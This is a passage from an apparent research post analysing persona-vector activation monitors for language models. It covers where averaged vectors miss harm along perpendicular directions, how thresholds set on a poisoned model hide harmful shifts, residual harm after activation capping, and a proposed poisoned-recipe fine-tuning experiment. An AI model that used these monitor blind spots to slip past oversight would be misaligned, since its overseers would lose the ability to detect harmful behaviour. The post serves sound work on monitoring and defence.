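This case favored the monitor because Su and colleagues trained the model to be evil in general, which is the trait the vector describes. Harm that involves a different trait might not raise the projections as much. The projections were also averaged over the response, so they could partly reflect malicious words that a text filter would have caught.

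A monitor that projects activations onto an averaged persona vector misses any interaction perpendicular to that vector. Suppose a persona shifts activations by 1 unit along one direction on every question, and also by 10 units along a perpendicular direction on questions about the sea. A vector computed without questions about the sea points only along the first direction. The persona's shift then has a projection of 1 on every question, including those about the sea.

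If 5 percent of the questions used to build the vector are about the sea, the average shift is (1, 0.5). The shift of (1, 10) on a question about the sea then has a projection of 5.4, while the shift on other questions has a projection of 0.9. Building the vector with even a few questions about the sea therefore puts the average response about the sea above the threshold of 4.65.

Lu and colleagues give examples of harm that the Assistant Axis does not measure well. The angel and demon roles lie at similar distances from the default Assistant, but the demon gives harmful answers more often. In a broader test, they had Qwen 3 32B play a role in one turn and gave it a harmful request in the next. The first turn's projection onto the axis had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers, so it accounted for 15 to 27 percent of the variation in that rate.

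Their experiments with *activation capping* support the same conclusion. The technique changes an activation only if its projection on the Assistant Axis falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0).

Capping raises projections below τ to τ and leaves the others unchanged. Capping 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama 3.3 70B reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent without lowering performance on four tests of ability. About 40 percent of the harmful responses remained, even though the capped layers no longer had projections below τ, so a monitor reading the axis at those layers after capping would show nothing unusual. The remaining harm may come from a persona's average effect, from its interaction with the question, or from something unrelated to personas.

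Measurement is needed to tell how often interactions are perpendicular to an averaged vector. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random shift of 10 units would typically have a projection of only about 0.16 on any given direction. Real interactions seem less scattered than random shifts. With the overlap Nadaf measured, a shift of 10 units within one subject's four dimensions would have a projection about 7 units long on another's.

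Nadaf also removed the persona directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful data. This reduced the rate of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. The result supports using averaged vectors, because it suggests that broad misalignment depends on directions shared across subjects. However, removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful behavior, and all the evidence comes from one model.

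A monitor could use several directions instead of one. A set of shared directions captured 89 to 94 percent of the space that Nadaf found for each of four subjects. The shared set came from those same subjects, so it might capture less of a new subject's space.

An interaction that lies along the vector can still be too small to trigger an alarm. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at 6, halfway between the default Assistant's average projection of 0 and an openly evil persona's average of 12. If another character raises projections by 5 on a single topic, and the standard deviation is again 2, only 31 percent of its responses on that topic will exceed the threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them but also flag more ordinary responses.

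### False alarms caused by questions

The projection also includes v·βⱼ, the effect of the question itself. This effect can push a response past a fixed threshold even when the persona has not changed, as with the probe that misclassified the analyst as the ghost.

Suppose ordinary responses have an average projection of 0 on most topics but 6 on grief, with a standard deviation of 2 in both cases. A threshold of 4.65 would flag 75 percent of ordinary responses about grief. Raising the threshold to 10.65 would cut that to 1 percent, but the monitor would then detect a shift of 10 on other topics only 37 percent of the time, down from 99.6 percent.

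Setting a separate threshold for each topic would avoid this trade-off. Unlike per-question centering, this is practical for live conversations because the developer can measure the usual range of projections on each topic in advance, but it requires labeling the topic of each conversation correctly.

The developer should set each threshold using responses from a model they trust. If a fine-tuned model often behaves badly on questions about the sea, and the developer uses that model's responses to set the threshold for that topic, the harmful shift will fall within the monitor's normal range.

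A threshold that works for capping can be a poor choice for an alarm. Lu and colleagues set their cap near the default Assistant's average projection. If the Assistant's projections are roughly symmetric around that average, about half of its ordinary responses fall below the cap. Capping hardly changes a response just below the threshold, but an alarm set at the same point would flag every response below it.

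When harmful responses are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 90 percent of harmful responses and 2 percent of the others, it will raise about 21 alarms per 1,000 responses, and on average fewer than one of them will be correct.

Projections onto persona vectors can also depend on how a text presents its subject. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compared two sets of training texts that teach a model false facts. One set was generated with a prompt to assert the false claim and never qualify it. The study projected activations from both sets onto eight persona vectors in Qwen3.6 27B, using the same 70 question-and-answer templates for each fact. Only sycophancy clearly separated the two sets on every fact. For evil and callousness, the difference had the opposite sign on three facts each.

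Averaging over facts would have hidden these disagreements. The consistent result for sycophancy isn't a clear sign of misalignment either, because telling the model to assert a claim without qualification already requires it to comply. *Knowingly Wrong* acknowledges that the detector may be responding to this framing.

### An experiment to test the whole argument

One existing dataset comes close to what is needed, but it contains ratings rather than activations. The revised version of *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* tested four model families on 30 questionnaire items about morality, with each item answered 10 times as each of 100 personas. It compared the original models with versions fine-tuned on insecure code and on secure code.

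The study summarizes the ratings with two numbers. *Susceptibility* measures how much ratings vary between personas. It is the standard deviation of the personas' mean ratings for each item, averaged over items. *Robustness* measures repeatability and is 1 divided by the average standard deviation of repeated ratings. After training on insecure code, susceptibility rose by 70 percent on average, and robustness fell by 75 percent. Training on secure code also lowered robustness, by 60 percent. Much of the loss in repeatability was therefore not specific to harmful data.

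Neither number measures the interaction between persona and item. On any one item, the differences between personas contain both their main effects and their interactions with that item, and susceptibility combines the two. Robustness measures only noise. Consider two sets of mean ratings:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **First set:** persona A | 1 | 1 |
| **First set:** persona B | 3 | 3 |
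| **Second set:** persona A | 1 | 3 |
| **Second set:** persona B | 3 | 1 |

The personas differ by 2 on every item in both sets, so susceptibility is the same. The difference is entirely a main effect in the first set and entirely an interaction in the second, where both personas average 2. The 70 percent increase could come from either a main effect or an interaction.

A shift toward extreme ratings could also increase both components. The share of GPT-4o's ratings at either end of the scale rose from 19 to 73 percent after training on insecure code, compared with 48 percent after training on secure code. The researchers have released their data, which include 10 repetitions per cell, so the mean-square formulas could separate persona, item, interaction and noise.

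The study's activation measure doesn't fill the gap, because its prompts contained no questions. At the final layer of Qwen3, the effective number of dimensions that distinguish personas fell by about 7 percentage points more with insecure code than with secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the extra drop was half a point.

Testing the full argument would require activations from a complete table in which some cells are known to be harmful. A researcher could create such cells in an open model using the fish recipes from Dubiński and colleagues, who generated both a safe and a poisonous recipe for every dish. The researcher could train one version of the model on a mixture with poisonous fish recipes and another on the same dishes with safe recipes, and use the original model as a third version.

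Each version would answer under 12 system prompts, one for the default Assistant and 11 for harmless or harmful characters. Each combination of version and system prompt would be one row, giving 36 rows. The columns would be 20 questions adapted to each of ten topics, such as the sea, railways and gardening. Five wordings of each system prompt would serve as replicates, bringing the total to 36,000 responses, about a ninth as many as Lu and colleagues generated for the roles in each of their models.

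The researcher would record activations at the last prompt token and while the model reads a common set of responses, so that differences in what the rows write can't create the result. The same table could then test each premise:

| Premise | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging discards the interaction | Compare the poisoned and safe versions' averaged vectors, then their activations on questions about the sea | The averages differ as much as the activations about the sea do |
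| Persona and topic interact | Estimate the row-by-topic variance component, with confidence intervals from resampling questions within topics | The component is close to zero |
| The interaction accompanies harm on one topic | Subtract the poisoned version's interaction with the sea while it answers, and compare with subtracting a random vector of the same length | Harmful answers are as common as before, or the random vector reduces them just as much |
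| An averaged monitor misses it | Build one monitor without questions about the sea and one with only those questions, and set both to flag 1 percent of the original model's responses | The two monitors detect similar shares of harmful answers about the sea |

The subtraction has to cover every response token and several layers, because Xu's experiment showed that persona information can easily bypass an edit at one position. The researcher should test the monitors on new questions about the sea and repeat the comparison with separate thresholds for each topic. Otherwise, a main effect of the sea questions could make either monitor look better or worse than it is.

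Most of the effort would go into collecting enough harmful answers. Getting 200 of them would take about 2,300 responses at the fishing trip's rate of 8.7 percent, and about 14,000 at the seafood dinner's rate of 1.4 percent. The researcher would need to sample the poisoned version's answers about the sea far more heavily than the rest of the table, and give each cell equal weight when estimating the variance components.
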